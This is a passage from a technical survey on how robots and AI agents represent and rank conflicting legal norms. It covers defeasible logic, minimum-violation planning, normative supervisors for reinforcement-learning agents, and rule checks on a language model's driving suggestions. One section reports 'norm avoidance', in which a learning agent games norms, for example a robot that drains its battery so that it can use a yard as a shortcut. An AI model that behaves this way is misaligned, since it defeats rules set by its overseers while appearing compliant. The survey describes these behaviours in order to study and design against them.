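- **A lower source of law that contradicts a higher one.** A hospital's policy tells its robots to film every patient they lift, but a statute forbids filming patients without consent. The robot should follow the statute, and someone should correct the policy.

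Software that treats these problems alike will keep misleading records. It might log a breach when an admitted robot drives in, or work around the hospital's policy every day without reporting that the policy is unlawful.

An institution can check its rules against higher law before giving them to a robot. In *Governing Governance*, King (2016) uses counts-as rules to check whether a lower institution's concrete rules could violate more abstract rules above them, such as those in directives or human rights charters. If they could, his method searches for the smallest additions, deletions and changes that would make the lower rules comply. In the hospital's case, deleting the filming rule and adding a consent condition are both small changes, so a person might still have to choose between them.

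### Rank, specificity and time

Lawyers have three traditional principles for deciding which of two conflicting rules prevails. The rule from the higher authority prevails under the principle of rank, the narrower rule under specificity, and the later rule under time.

These principles can conflict. Suppose a town bans all vehicles from a lane in 2019, and in 2024 the operator of a neighbouring site writes a rule that lets delivery robots use it. The town's ban has the higher rank, but the operator's rule is more specific and more recent. The ban should prevail because rank normally comes first. Otherwise, anyone could escape a higher rule by writing a newer and narrower one.

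Rank doesn't help if the same body wrote both rules. Suppose the town council exempted delivery robots in 2019 and then banned "all vehicles" in 2024. The exemption prevails if the more specific rule takes priority, but the ban prevails if the later one does. By a traditional maxim, a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one, but this is only a presumption. The council may have meant to end every exemption, and an engineer can't tell from the dates and wording alone whether it did.

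Sometimes neither rule is narrower overall. If the ban covers all vehicles between eight and nine in the morning, and the exemption covers delivery robots at any hour, the ban applies to fewer hours but the exemption applies to fewer vehicles. Both rules then apply to a delivery robot in the lane at half past eight.

The superiority relation in defeasible deontic logic can store whichever ranking the engineer chooses, but not the reason for it, so the engineer should record the reason separately. If the town re-enacts an old rule, for example, someone has to review every ranking that depended on the rule's date.

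### Seven levels of rules for home rehabilitation

Borboni, Pedrazzi and Zanoletti, in *Normative-Aware Ontology for Assistive Robotics*, apply ranking by source to robots that help with rehabilitation at home. Their example is a stroke patient in Italy who exercises at home with a caregiver's help and a physiotherapist's remote supervision. They rank the rules in seven levels, with the highest first:

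1. Binding law, such as data protection law
2. Regulatory guidance, such as national rules on telemedicine
3. Mandatory standards
4. Recognised clinical or organisational guidelines
5. Institutional policies
6. Clinical protocols for a particular condition
7. Device and system rules, such as safety limits during operation

A plan can go ahead only if its higher-ranked preconditions hold and no overriding rule blocks it.

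Ranking device rules below clinical protocols looks risky. "Stop if the patient pulls away" would be a device rule, so on a strict reading, a clinical protocol requiring ten repetitions would override it. The designer could avoid this by also entering the stop as a risk control that medical device law requires. In one of Borboni and colleagues' scenarios, the system interrupts a session because the network connection is poor, and it justifies this by ranking safety above continuity, which orders rules by what they protect rather than by their source.

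Ranking rules by level also leaves rules at the same level unranked. If one law required deleting a recording and another required preserving it, the modeller would have to add a ranking between them.

Borboni and colleagues take much of their vocabulary from IEEE 7007, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE that defines terms for ethically driven robots. This includes its distinctions among situations, plans, actions, communications and accountability. They also follow the standard in treating an explanation as something provided for a particular audience, with an agent accountable for its content, so a clinician and a patient can receive different explanations of the same decision. They use the standard to describe and explain decisions, and the seven levels to determine which rule prevails.

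### From missing consent to a blocked session

The system has three reasoning layers, which run in this order:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| OWL, the ontology language | Classifies the session and checks that the descriptions are consistent |
| SHACL, a language for validating data | Checks that the required evidence is present and valid |
| SWRL, a language for if-then rules | Derives whether the session is permitted, prohibited or permitted with safeguards |

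One scenario concerns a session with only a caregiver present, for which the system has no record of consent to video:

1. The OWL reasoner classifies the session as one that requires video.
2. The SHACL check looks for consent to video for this purpose and finds none.
3. The system stores the failed check as evidence for its decision.
4. The SWRL rules derive a violation of a requirement under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which ranks above the clinical workflow.
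5. The rules classify the session as prohibited, so the system blocks it.
6. The system produces an explanation that the legal requirement defeated the caregiver-session protocol because the consent didn't cover enough.

The law and the protocol don't contradict each other in this case, because the session could satisfy both if the patient consented to video. Similarly, in a second scenario, the system blocks a balance exercise only until it has evidence of risk controls, such as a caregiver's presence and a briefing on preventing falls.

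Missing evidence sometimes triggers a warning instead of a block. For example, when the usability documents for a caregiver's task are incomplete, the system issues a warning and permits the task with a guided tutorial. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which gaps are violations and which are warnings, and that decision can determine whether a patient exercises that day.

### Why missing data is "unknown" in one layer and a "violation" in another

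As with Slootweg and colleagues' health records, the OWL reasoner makes the open-world assumption, so it can't treat a missing record as proof that something didn't happen. The patient might have signed a paper form that nobody has entered, so her consent is unknown.

The SHACL check makes a closed-world assumption about the evidence it requires, so it reports a violation if the database contains no valid record of consent.

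Both assumptions are reasonable for their purposes. The system shouldn't claim that a patient refused when it doesn't know whether she did, and it shouldn't start filming without evidence that she agreed.

"Violation" here means that the data failed a check, not that somebody broke the law. These results come from sessions in which the safeguard worked and nobody filmed the patient, so an auditor would be wrong to count them as privacy breaches.

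### Overriding in languages that don't withdraw conclusions

OWL and SWRL are monotonic, which means that new facts can add conclusions but never remove any. Overriding seems to need exactly that removal. Consider two simplified rules for a session s:

- FollowsProtocol(s) → Permitted(s)
- LacksVideoConsent(s) → Prohibited(s)

If a session follows the protocol but lacks consent, both rules apply and the session is both permitted and prohibited. If the ontology also states that nothing can be both, the OWL reasoner reports an inconsistency. This detects the conflict but doesn't resolve it. Both conclusions would still stand even if the ontology stored a rank for each rule.

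The usual solution is to delay the lower-ranked conclusion until the system has checked the higher-ranked rules:

FollowsProtocol(s) ∧ LegalGateEnabled(s) → Permitted(s).

The SHACL layer in Borboni and colleagues' design computes a legal gate with this name. Without consent, the gate stays closed and the rule never applies, so there's no conclusion to withdraw. But this makes the priority part of the rule's conditions, so a designer who adds a new overriding law has to make sure the gate covers it.

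Changes in the evidence can also produce conflicting conclusions. In the balance exercise, the system first concludes that the exercise is blocked and later that it complies. If the first conclusion remained in the data, both would hold. Borboni and colleagues rerun the whole process whenever the evidence changes, which works only if the software first deletes its previous conclusions. They don't describe that step or print their SWRL rules, and they leave more defeasible reasoning to future work.

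Borboni and colleagues illustrate the system with scenarios but haven't deployed it or evaluated it with users, so it's still unknown how often it would block useful sessions because of missing paperwork.

### Norms that people change while the robot works

People can change their instructions far more often than legislatures change the law. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) presents a method for tracking one person's instructions as they change. The software stores each instruction with the context in which it applies, the behaviour it covers, when the person gave it, and whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible.

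The method only has to decide whether an act is allowed, so it treats both obligations and options as permissions. It also needs a default for acts nobody has mentioned. Olson and colleagues forbid sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, unless the person has permitted them, and allow harmless acts, such as walking, unless the person has forbidden them.

If a permission and a ban both apply, the result depends on their scope and order:

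| | The ban came first | The ban came later |
|---|---|---|
| **The ban covers everything that the permission covers** | The permission prevails | The ban prevails |
| **The ban covers only part of it** | The ban prevails for that part | The ban prevails for that part |

An example from their test data shows how this works. Plato tells the software that he likes juice and soda. He says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." Socrates asks what Plato likes. The software considers whether it may tell him about the juice:

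1. The permission covers sharing Plato's preference for juice with anyone, including Socrates.
2. The ban also covers this act, because juice is a drink and Socrates is asking.
3. The ban doesn't cover everything in the permission, which also allows sharing the preference with other people.
4. The ban therefore prevails for Socrates, even though the permission came later.

The software tells Socrates that it can't say. If Plato had said, "You may share my preferences about juice with Socrates," the earlier ban would have covered everything the permission allowed, and the later permission would have prevailed.

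The method favours bans when the more specific rule is the older one. Suppose a user named Karli says, "You may share my medical records," and also says not to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The narrower ban prevails, whichever statement came first. But if she says, "You must share my health conditions with my children," and later forbids sharing her medical records, the broad ban cancels the narrower instruction.

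This caution suits privacy, but it could be dangerous elsewhere. Suppose Karli tells a care robot to inform any ambulance crew about her allergy, and a month later tells it not to share her medical records. The robot would say nothing to the crew. Under the maxim that a specific law overrides a general one, the instruction about the allergy would still apply. A robot that noticed the conflict when Karli gave the second instruction could ask her what she meant.

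### Norms as guard rails on plans

Olson and colleagues built the method into SocialBot, a dialogue program that answers questions about people's preferences. They use norms as guard rails, so a plan can run only if a check shows that the action is permissible. When a user, Jan, asks what Karli likes, SocialBot looks up Karli's preferences and then checks whether Karli's instructions permit it to tell Jan. Because the program stores each person's instructions separately, Jan can't lift a ban that Karli has set.

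The guard rail only blocks actions and never prompts SocialBot to act. If Karli says that SocialBot *must* tell her children about her health, the program is then permitted to tell them, but the guard rail doesn't make it do so. A care robot with only this kind of guard rail could comply with every ban without ever delivering medicine.

The order of the checks also lets Socrates tell whether Plato has stated a preference. SocialBot replies "I don't know" if it has no preference on record, and "Sorry I can't say" if it has one but may not share it. Using the same reply in both cases would fix this.

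To test SocialBot, Olson and colleagues wrote 1,536 artificial dialogues that covered the different types of conflict. Each contained two preferences, two instructions and a question, and the researchers labelled the right answer by hand. SocialBot answered every question correctly.

This result is good evidence that the program applies the method correctly to simple sentences. The paper also shows that random guessing would almost never achieve it, but that is a very weak standard. The test doesn't measure whether people would agree with the labels. For example, Plato may have meant his later permission about juice to include Socrates. The only action tested was sharing preferences, and Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't weigh several people's norms against each other.

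### Choosing the least violation

A guard rail helps little when every available plan, including doing nothing, breaks a rule. In that case, a robot can use least-violation planning, also called minimum-violation planning, to look for the plan whose violations matter least.

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) describes an early method, which gives the robot a reward for each rule it satisfies and picks the plan with the highest total. Several minor rules can then outweigh a major one. For example, avoiding a collision might earn 10 points, while staying in lane, keeping to the speed limit and keeping a safe distance earn 4 each. The robot would therefore choose a plan that collides but satisfies the other three rules, for 12 points, over one that avoids the collision but breaks them, for 10.

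One way to enforce a strict ranking is to make the reward for satisfying each rule larger than the sum of the rewards for all lower-ranked rules. This works if each rule is simply satisfied or broken. But Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that when rules can be violated to different degrees, there is in general no set of weights that reproduces a strict ranking.

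Under a strict ranking, the plan that violates the top rule less is better, and each lower rule matters only if the plans tie on every rule above it. To compare plans quickly, Halder and colleagues round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the results into one number, with the top rule in the leading digits. The better plan has the smaller number.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, allow some rules to remain unranked. In their rulebooks, each rule measures how badly a plan violates it. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Three paths towards an obstacle illustrate this:

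| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes |
| b | No | No | Yes |
| c | No | Yes | No |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest, so path a is the worst. If staying in lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, path b is best, and reversing that order makes path c best. If nobody ranks these two rules, neither b nor c is better, and the car may take either. Censi and colleagues saw the same change of path when they swapped the two rules in planning experiments for a research car at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company.

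Poor planning can also cause a conflict. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that starts to overtake a long truck shortly before a no-overtaking sign. The paper shows that a planner with a short horizon detects no violation until the car can no longer return to its lane in time. A least-violation ranking would then choose the smallest remaining violation, although the car could have avoided any violation by waiting behind the truck.

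### Why the ranking is a legal choice

In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, two vehicles suddenly appeared in the planner's model of the scene, about 12 m ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. Both were moving slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². It needed 9.5²/(2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 m, to stop, so it could not avoid a collision.

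When the rules treated all collisions alike, the planner had the car swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The car instead stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way when collisions that were its fault were ranked as worse than those other drivers caused. That ranking protected the car's owner or maker from blame but made the impact faster. Engineers can predict both impact speeds, but they can't determine through engineering alone whether avoiding fault should matter more than reducing harm.

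The way a rule measures violations can matter as much as its rank. Censi and colleagues suggest two measures for a limit of 45 km/h. One is the time spent above the limit, and the other multiplies that time by the greatest excess speed. Compare ten seconds at a steady 50 km/h with four seconds at 65 km/h:

| Plan | Time above the limit | Time × greatest excess |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h for 10 s | 10 | 50 |
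| 65 km/h for 4 s | 4 | 80 |

The first measure ranks the faster plan higher, while the second ranks the slower one higher. Both plans break the speed limit, and the limit alone doesn't determine which breach is less serious.

Uncertainty adds another choice. A car can almost always reduce its risk of collision slightly by driving more slowly, so under a strict ranking the rules below safety would hardly ever matter. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives each rule a threshold and counts only the risk above it:

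excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0).

Suppose plan A has a collision risk of 0.2 on some scale and plan B has a risk of 0.8. If the threshold is 1, neither plan exceeds it, so they are compared on the next rule. If the threshold is 0.5, plan B exceeds it by 0.3, so plan A is better whatever the lower rules require. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how much danger other road users must accept for the sake of lower rules.

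The right order can also depend on a vehicle's legal status. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, allows progress to rank above rules about the road for an ambulance on duty, so the ambulance can temporarily drive against traffic. The software then needs information about whether the ambulance is on duty, which is an institutional fact.

A plan with the least violation still breaks a rule. If traffic law contains an exception for passing a broken-down lorry, a car may lawfully cross a solid line to do so. If only the manufacturer's ranking allows the crossing, the car breaks the law, and a court may disagree with the manufacturer that the breach is minor. The software should therefore store legal exceptions separately from the manufacturer's priorities.

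Censi and colleagues conclude that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public discussion. Manufacturers would make the remaining choices. In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They considered the order of those groups open to debate, except that human safety should come first.

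UN News (2026) reports on an international regulation that requires manufacturers to show that their vehicles comply with traffic rules, using simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. If a test includes a broken-down lorry blocking the lane beside a solid white line, its designers must first decide whether a car that crosses the line should pass or fail.

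## Making the norms constrain plans and learned behaviour

A ranking settles which rules should prevail, but it changes nothing until the robot's software uses it to choose what to do. There are five points at which a norm can affect that choice:

| Where the norm acts | What it guarantees | What it needs from the capability model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting actions before planning | No plan contains a deleted action | Conditions that separate the unlawful uses of an action from the lawful ones |
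| Rejecting finished plans | The robot never starts a plan that the model predicts will break a rule | The effects of the whole sequence, including timing and side effects |
| Pricing violations | The robot breaks a rule only when that costs less than the alternatives | A mark on every violation, and the cost of every option, including stopping |
| Supervising each action at run time | The robot takes no action that immediately breaks a rule if a lawful one is available | Current facts, and the next effects of each action |
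| Shaping a learned policy | Usually fewer violations in situations like those in training, but nothing about any single action | A training environment that behaves like the real one, and a reliable test for violations |

Each guarantee depends on how accurate and complete the underlying model is. All five methods miss any side effect that nobody has recorded in the model, such as the gate swinging across a cycle path.

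The methods also differ in how much of a plan they check. Suppose the robot's admission ends at 18:00 and it enters at 17:55 to collect a signature that takes ten minutes. Entering and waiting are both lawful, so deleting unlawful actions removes neither. A supervisor that checks only the next action also lets the robot in. A program that checks the whole plan can predict that the robot will still be inside at 18:05.

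### A price or a prohibition

A hypothetical robot has two routes to a loading bay. The lawful route takes 40 s, while the other takes 30 s but breaks one rule. The planner adds a time penalty, in seconds, for each violation and picks the route with the lower total.

| Treatment of the violation | Lawful route | Violating route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 s | 40 s | 35 s | Violating |
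| Penalty of 15 s | 40 s | 45 s | Lawful |
| Hard constraint | 40 s | Excluded | Lawful |

The penalty works only if it exceeds the time the violation saves, which is 10 s here but changes with the traffic. If a parked van slows the lawful route to 50 s, a robot with the 15 s penalty breaks the rule again. A robot under the hard constraint takes the lawful route however long the delay.

A penalty can also fail to deter violations when the robot learns by trial and error. Suppose the training software detects only 60% of violations. The average penalty is then 0.6 × 15 = 9 s, so the average total for the violating route is 39 s, and the robot learns to take it. Testing the 15 s penalty in a planner with perfect information would not reveal this problem.

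### When no lawful route remains

Suppose a flood closes the lawful route. Under the hard constraint, the planner finds no plan, so the robot stops if it has been programmed to do so when planning fails. A planner that must deliver and can only penalise violations takes the remaining, unlawful route however large the finite penalty, because it has no alternative. To let it give up, the engineer must also set a penalty for failing to deliver. If that penalty is 60 s, a robot with a 15 s violation penalty takes the route, for a total of 45 s, while one with a 40 s violation penalty stops because the route would total 70 s.

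Stopping is often the lawful choice. If the robot is in an empty yard and has no legal duty to deliver, waiting breaks no rule, so a least-violation planner would also wait. But if the robot is in a fire lane, waiting breaks a rule too. A hard constraint then excludes both waiting and driving on, and the robot would probably stay in the fire lane because its software had no plan to move it. A least-violation planner can compare blocking the fire lane with briefly crossing a staff area, and leave if the fire rule ranks higher.

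For most rules, it seems best to search for a lawful plan first and use the ranking only if there is none. The robot should then also tell a person, since someone may be able to open another route or authorise the crossing.

### Obligations as conditions on a plan

Obligations often depend on what happened earlier, so a planner can't always check them one action at a time. *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents* (Panagiotidi, 2014) translates obligations into temporal logic so that a planner can test a whole sequence of states. The method is for agents that can break norms. In one of the thesis's examples, a firefighter must call reinforcements before entering a burning building, but might reasonably go in first if the nearest station is far away.

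Each norm applies to a role and has five parts. For a rule about red lights, they are:

- **Activation (A):** the person is driving.
- **Maintenance (M):** the person has not crossed a red light.
- **Discharge (D):** the person is no longer driving.
- **Repair (R):** the person has paid a fine of 100.
- **Timeout (t):** the repair must come within 50 units of time.

In slightly simplified form, a plan fulfils the norm if it satisfies any one of three formulas:

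1. ALWAYS ¬A. The person never drives.
2. ¬A UNTIL (A ∧ (M UNTIL D)). The person drives and crosses no red light before the journey ends.
3. ¬A UNTIL (A ∧ (M UNTIL (¬M ∧ EVENTUALLY within t R))). The person crosses a red light and then pays in time.

If a driver sets off at time 2, crosses a red light at time 5 and pays at time 40, the third formula holds, because the payment comes 35 units after the breach. A payment at time 60 comes 55 units after the breach, so the norm has failed.

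Panagiotidi builds norms into a planner in two ways. One uses temporal formulas to control the planner's search. The other adds each norm's stages (active, violated, discharged and failed) to the planning model as ordinary facts. In both cases, the planner weighs the benefit of reaching the goal against the penalty for ignoring norms. The test scenario is a simulated pizza delivery under traffic laws.

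Under the third formula, a driver who runs the light and pays the fine has complied, as under the compensation operator in defeasible deontic logic. An engineer who used the three formulas as a hard constraint would therefore let any driver who can pay the fine of 100 run the light. The engineer needs to penalise the violation itself, separately from the fine.

Repeated breaches are also a problem for Panagiotidi's temporal formulas, which can't represent a norm that returns from "violated" to "active". If a driver runs a second red light before paying the fine for the first, the second breach doesn't register. The thesis suggests creating another instance of the norm for each further breach. In the example, though, Panagiotidi deliberately simplifies the fact "fine paid" so that it doesn't record which offence the payment was for, which means one payment could settle several offences.

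### Arkin's ethical governor

When a planner has to share control with software that doesn't represent norms, a separate program can check actions just before the robot performs them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a well-known early version for armed robots in the late 2000s, with funding from the US Army. His "ethical governor" checks attacks proposed by the robot's other software before the weapon can fire.

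The governor blocks any attack that violates a prohibition taken from the laws of war. It also blocks any attack that no order or rule of engagement requires, so the absence of a prohibition is not enough to permit lethal force. If an attack passes both tests, the governor searches for a weapon and a way of using it that keep the expected harm to civilians within limits. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

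Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009) and demonstrated it in simulation. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor prevents the attack because the site is protected. The simulation supplied the facts about who and what was there, so the demonstration showed that the program could apply a prohibition to given facts, but not that a robot could tell fighters from mourners or recognise that a wounded fighter was no longer a lawful target.

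Arkin and Jaeeun Shim later adapted the design for a civilian robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an earlier framework for learning agents, AJAR, which has a governor of the same general kind. Arkin's governor only stops the agent, whereas AJAR's trains it by judging its conduct and converting the judgement into a number that the agent learns to maximise.

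### A supervisor for an agent that has already learned

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. It estimates the total future reward of taking each action a in each situation s, written Q(s, a), and normally takes the action with the highest value. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) adds a "normative supervisor", first developed with colleagues in 2021, that limits which actions the agent may choose from without changing their estimated values.

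Most of the tests use the computer game Pac-Man. The player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and the player can then eat them for extra points. One set of norms makes Pac-Man "vegan", so that it must not eat ghosts. At each move, the supervisor does the following:

1. It turns the state of the game into facts, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and whether a ghost is scared.
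2. It adds the norms as rules in defeasible deontic logic. These include counts-as rules, such as the rule that moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach to the north.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves would break a norm.
4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q among the rest.

If the values are 90 for north, 70 for east and 10 for stopping, and the agent would eat a scared ghost by moving north, it goes east.

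The simplest version of the first step treats missing information as false, as an answer set program does. A robot that failed to detect a cyclist would therefore report to its supervisor that no cyclist was there.

#### Two ways to test an action

Neufeld offers two versions of the third step. The faster one runs the theorem prover once and removes any action that the rules directly forbid. It goes wrong when either of two actions would fulfil a duty. Suppose a robot must notify the booth, and can do so by radio or by driving there. If the engineer adds a rule that derives a duty to perform each qualifying action, the program treats both as compulsory. Since the robot can do only one thing at a time, each duty forbids the other action, and the program removes both.

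The slower version assumes, for each action in turn, that the agent has taken it, then checks whether any duty is left unfulfilled. Sending the radio message and driving to the booth each fulfil the duty, so both stay available. This requires at least one run of the theorem prover for every possible action.

#### When no action complies

If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor chooses a "lesser evil". The slower version picks the action that leaves the fewest duties unfulfilled, and the faster one uses a similar count of rules. Neufeld also tested a norm requiring Pac-Man to stand still while eating a ghost, if it eats one at all. In a recorded position where every move had been equally bad, adding this contrary-to-duty obligation made stopping the only recommended action.

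Counting violations treats all norms as equally serious. To give the blue ghost more protection than the orange one, Neufeld adds a second rule against eating it. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man then ate about 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones. This is a clumsy way to set priorities in law because, unlike an explicit least-violation ranking, it makes a ban's weight depend on how the law is drafted. A ban that one statute spreads over three provisions would get three times the weight of a ban that another statute states once.

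#### Results in the game

Each row reports 1,000 games with the supervisor and the vegan norm:

| Setting | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 46.6% | 0 |
| Full maze | 90.7% | 0.043 |
| Full maze, with power pellets off limits | 13.9% | 0 |

In the small maze, the same agent had won 68.5% of its games without the supervisor, so obeying the norm made it win much less often. In the full maze, Pac-Man still ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. Neufeld examined the supervisor's violation reports and found that Pac-Man had no lawful move in any of these cases. It was nearly always caught in a passage between two scared ghosts, and once in a dead end.

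The supervisor had let Pac-Man walk into those positions because it checks only the next move. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car on a one-way street that leads to a private road. The supervisor intervenes only when the car reaches the private road, and by then the car must either trespass or reverse illegally.

Banning the power pellets solved the problem, because the ghosts never became edible. But the agent had learned its values without the ban, and they sometimes still favoured the forbidden square. When the ban blocked that move, the agent's next choice could be to stop, and it might then wait there until a ghost caught it. It lost most of its games this way or by getting trapped, even though a player can win without eating any power pellets.

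Another failure came from an incomplete description of an action's effects. In a trial of 100 games under a "vegetarian" norm, which protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man ate that ghost once without the supervisor reporting a violation. Both had moved into a power pellet's square at the same moment. The game made the ghost scared before resolving the collision, but the supervisor had checked the move while the ghost was still dangerous. A robot could break a rule in the same way if its own movement changed the status of something nearby.

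SPINdle took 1.1 ms on average to draw its conclusions in the vegan tests, and the fallback took 45.6 ms. Those times are for rule sets that rarely exceeded 50 rules, in a game that supplied its facts without error.

### Bringing the norms into training

An agent can avoid dead ends if it learns about the norms along with its task. Neufeld's second method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, trains the agent to do its original task and, as a second objective, to avoid the penalty it receives when the supervisor finds a violation. The penalty also lowers the value of the earlier actions that led to the violation, so a car can learn not to enter the street that leads to the private road. Neufeld finds both methods effective but flawed, and recommends using them together. Training then gives the agent some foresight, while the supervisor still checks each action in situations that training didn't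 cover.

Alcaraz's pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, builds on that training method but changes how the system decides whether a norm applies. Neufeld's supervisor uses one set of rules, with exceptions and priorities that a designer has written, whereas Alcaraz uses several advisers, which represent stakeholders who may disagree. An argument can defeat a norm in one situation, and a further argument can restore it. For example, a ban on stopping in the road might not apply when a passenger is ill, but apply again if the car has stopped on a level crossing. A symbolic program evaluates the arguments, and the agent learns from the resulting judgements. The experiments use versions of a simulated taxi task.

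Writing the arguments by hand is slow, so the pipeline includes an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons that defeat or restore a norm. As a result, some exceptions come from patterns in past decisions. A lawyer would need to check that each of these exceptions has a basis in the law, since officials may have overlooked the same breach for years without making it lawful.

Alcaraz also identifies norm avoidance, in which a learning agent games the norms, much as other agents collect rewards without doing the intended task. Suppose a site bans robots from a yard but lets them cross it to reach a charger when their batteries are low. A robot that learns to run down its battery can use the yard as a short cut every day. It never breaks the ban, so a penalty for violations has no effect.

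The tests of possible remedies vary whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, whether a fully compliant route exists, and whether a second goal forces the agent into a state where the norm no longer applies. These distinctions matter because it is often proper for an agent to make a ban inapplicable, as the delivery robot does when it asks the guard to admit it. A remedy that punished every such act would teach the robot not to ask for permission, so the designer has to say which exceptions the robot may bring about and how.

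### Checking a language model's driving decisions

A language model can also propose actions for a supervisor to check. In SanDRA, the automated driving system developed by Lin and colleagues, a model receives a written description of the traffic and returns a ranked list of manoeuvres. Each combines a change of speed, such as accelerating or stopping, with a choice of lane. The system then takes four steps:

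1. It translates the first manoeuvre into a temporal formula and joins it to formulas for three German traffic rules, which concern safe distance, unnecessary abrupt braking and the speed limit.
2. It calculates the car's reachable states, which are the positions and speeds the car could have at each moment ahead while following the formulas and avoiding other vehicles.
3. If no reachable state is left at some moment within the planning period, it rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next one.
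4. If it rejects them all, the car carries out a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a standstill.

Calculating the exact set of reachable states is generally infeasible, so the system uses a slightly larger set that contains all of them. If this set is empty, the manoeuvre cannot comply with the rules, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that it can. A separate program still has to find a path within the set, and if it can't, the system uses the fail-safe plan.

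In one example, a car approaches a traffic light at 7.7 m/s, and the user has asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, suggests three options in order: accelerating into the right lane, moving into that lane at a steady speed, or slowing down in the present lane. The check rejects the first two because they lead to a collision. The third avoids a collision but breaks the traffic rules, because the car is already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car therefore carries out the fail-safe plan and stops. The abrupt stop doesn't count as a violation because it falls under the system's definition of justified braking.

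#### How well the checks worked

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, another driving system based on a language model, in a motorway simulator. Each run lasted up to 30 steps. The table gives averages for 30 runs in dense traffic on four lanes. Both versions of SanDRA in the table allow for a wide range of behaviour by other drivers, not only the most likely.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps free of collisions and violations | Distance travelled | Steps in fail-safe mode |
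|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | Not applicable |
| SanDRA, collision check only | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, with traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

The paper's "success rate" of 100% means that the car never crashed. Even when the check included the traffic rules, the car broke at least one of them in about 30% of its steps. Many runs began with the car too close to the car ahead, so it was breaking a rule before it made a decision. It then had to brake hard to open a gap, which partly explains the short distances and the frequent use of the fail-safe plan.

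DiLu's 8 compliant steps understate its compliance, because its runs often ended early in a crash. It averaged 18.8 steps before a collision, so about 43% of the steps it drove were compliant. SanDRA's rate was 47% with the collision check alone and 70% with the traffic rules. Preventing collisions therefore raised legal compliance per step only slightly, and most of the improvement came from checking the traffic rules.

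Thirty runs are too few to establish that a collision rate is close to zero, and these runs used only ten starting positions, three times each. The system's mathematical guarantee is a stronger argument for its safety, but it assumes that other drivers stay within the modelled limits and follow the assumed traffic rules, and it has not been tested on a real car.

Including the rules in the language model's prompt was a poor substitute for checking its suggestions against them. In a separate test on recorded city traffic, describing the three rules in the prompt only slightly increased how often a safe manoeuvre appeared at the top of the model's list. Checking the suggestions took 0.033 s, whereas GPT-4o took 5.56 s on average to produce them, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 77 m.

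Checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane without a language model was also faster than waiting for GPT-4o. These timings exclude the traffic-rule formulas, which would make the check slower. If the check were still fast enough with those formulas included, a designer could have the checker find every acceptable manoeuvre first and use a language model, if at all, only to choose among them.

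## Measuring compliance and tracing failures

A check on a robot's next action can approve an illegal action if the robot's recorded facts or its model's predictions are wrong. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors matter, using a simulated robot arm whose planner follows rules written in defeasible deontic logic (DDL).

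### A forbidden cell and a coloured sign

The arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. Each cell is 0.133 m wide, and the cube is 0.09 m wide. The cube starts in one of the eight outer cells and has to reach the opposite one. The direct route crosses the centre cell, which is normally forbidden.

A coloured sign can change this. When it turns yellow, the cube must first go to one of two yellow cells, which Waldner and colleagues compare to scanning a key card at a checkpoint. The rules, put into words, are:

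| Rule | What it provides |
|---|---|
| R1 | The cube must stay on the grid |
| R2 | The cube must not be in the centre cell |
| R3 | If the sign is red, the cube must be in the centre cell |
| R4 | If the sign is green, the cube may be in the centre cell (outranks R2 and R10) |
| R5 | If the sign is yellow, the cube must go to a yellow cell |
| R7 | Reaching a yellow cell turns the sign green, or red if the cube has already been in the centre |
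| R8 | If the cube may move, it must go to its goal cell |
| R9 | If the cube may be in the centre and may also stay out of it, it must not move |
| R10 | The cube must not be in the centre, and if it is, it must leave |
| R11 | If the sign is white, the cube must return to its starting cell (used only in a second experiment) |

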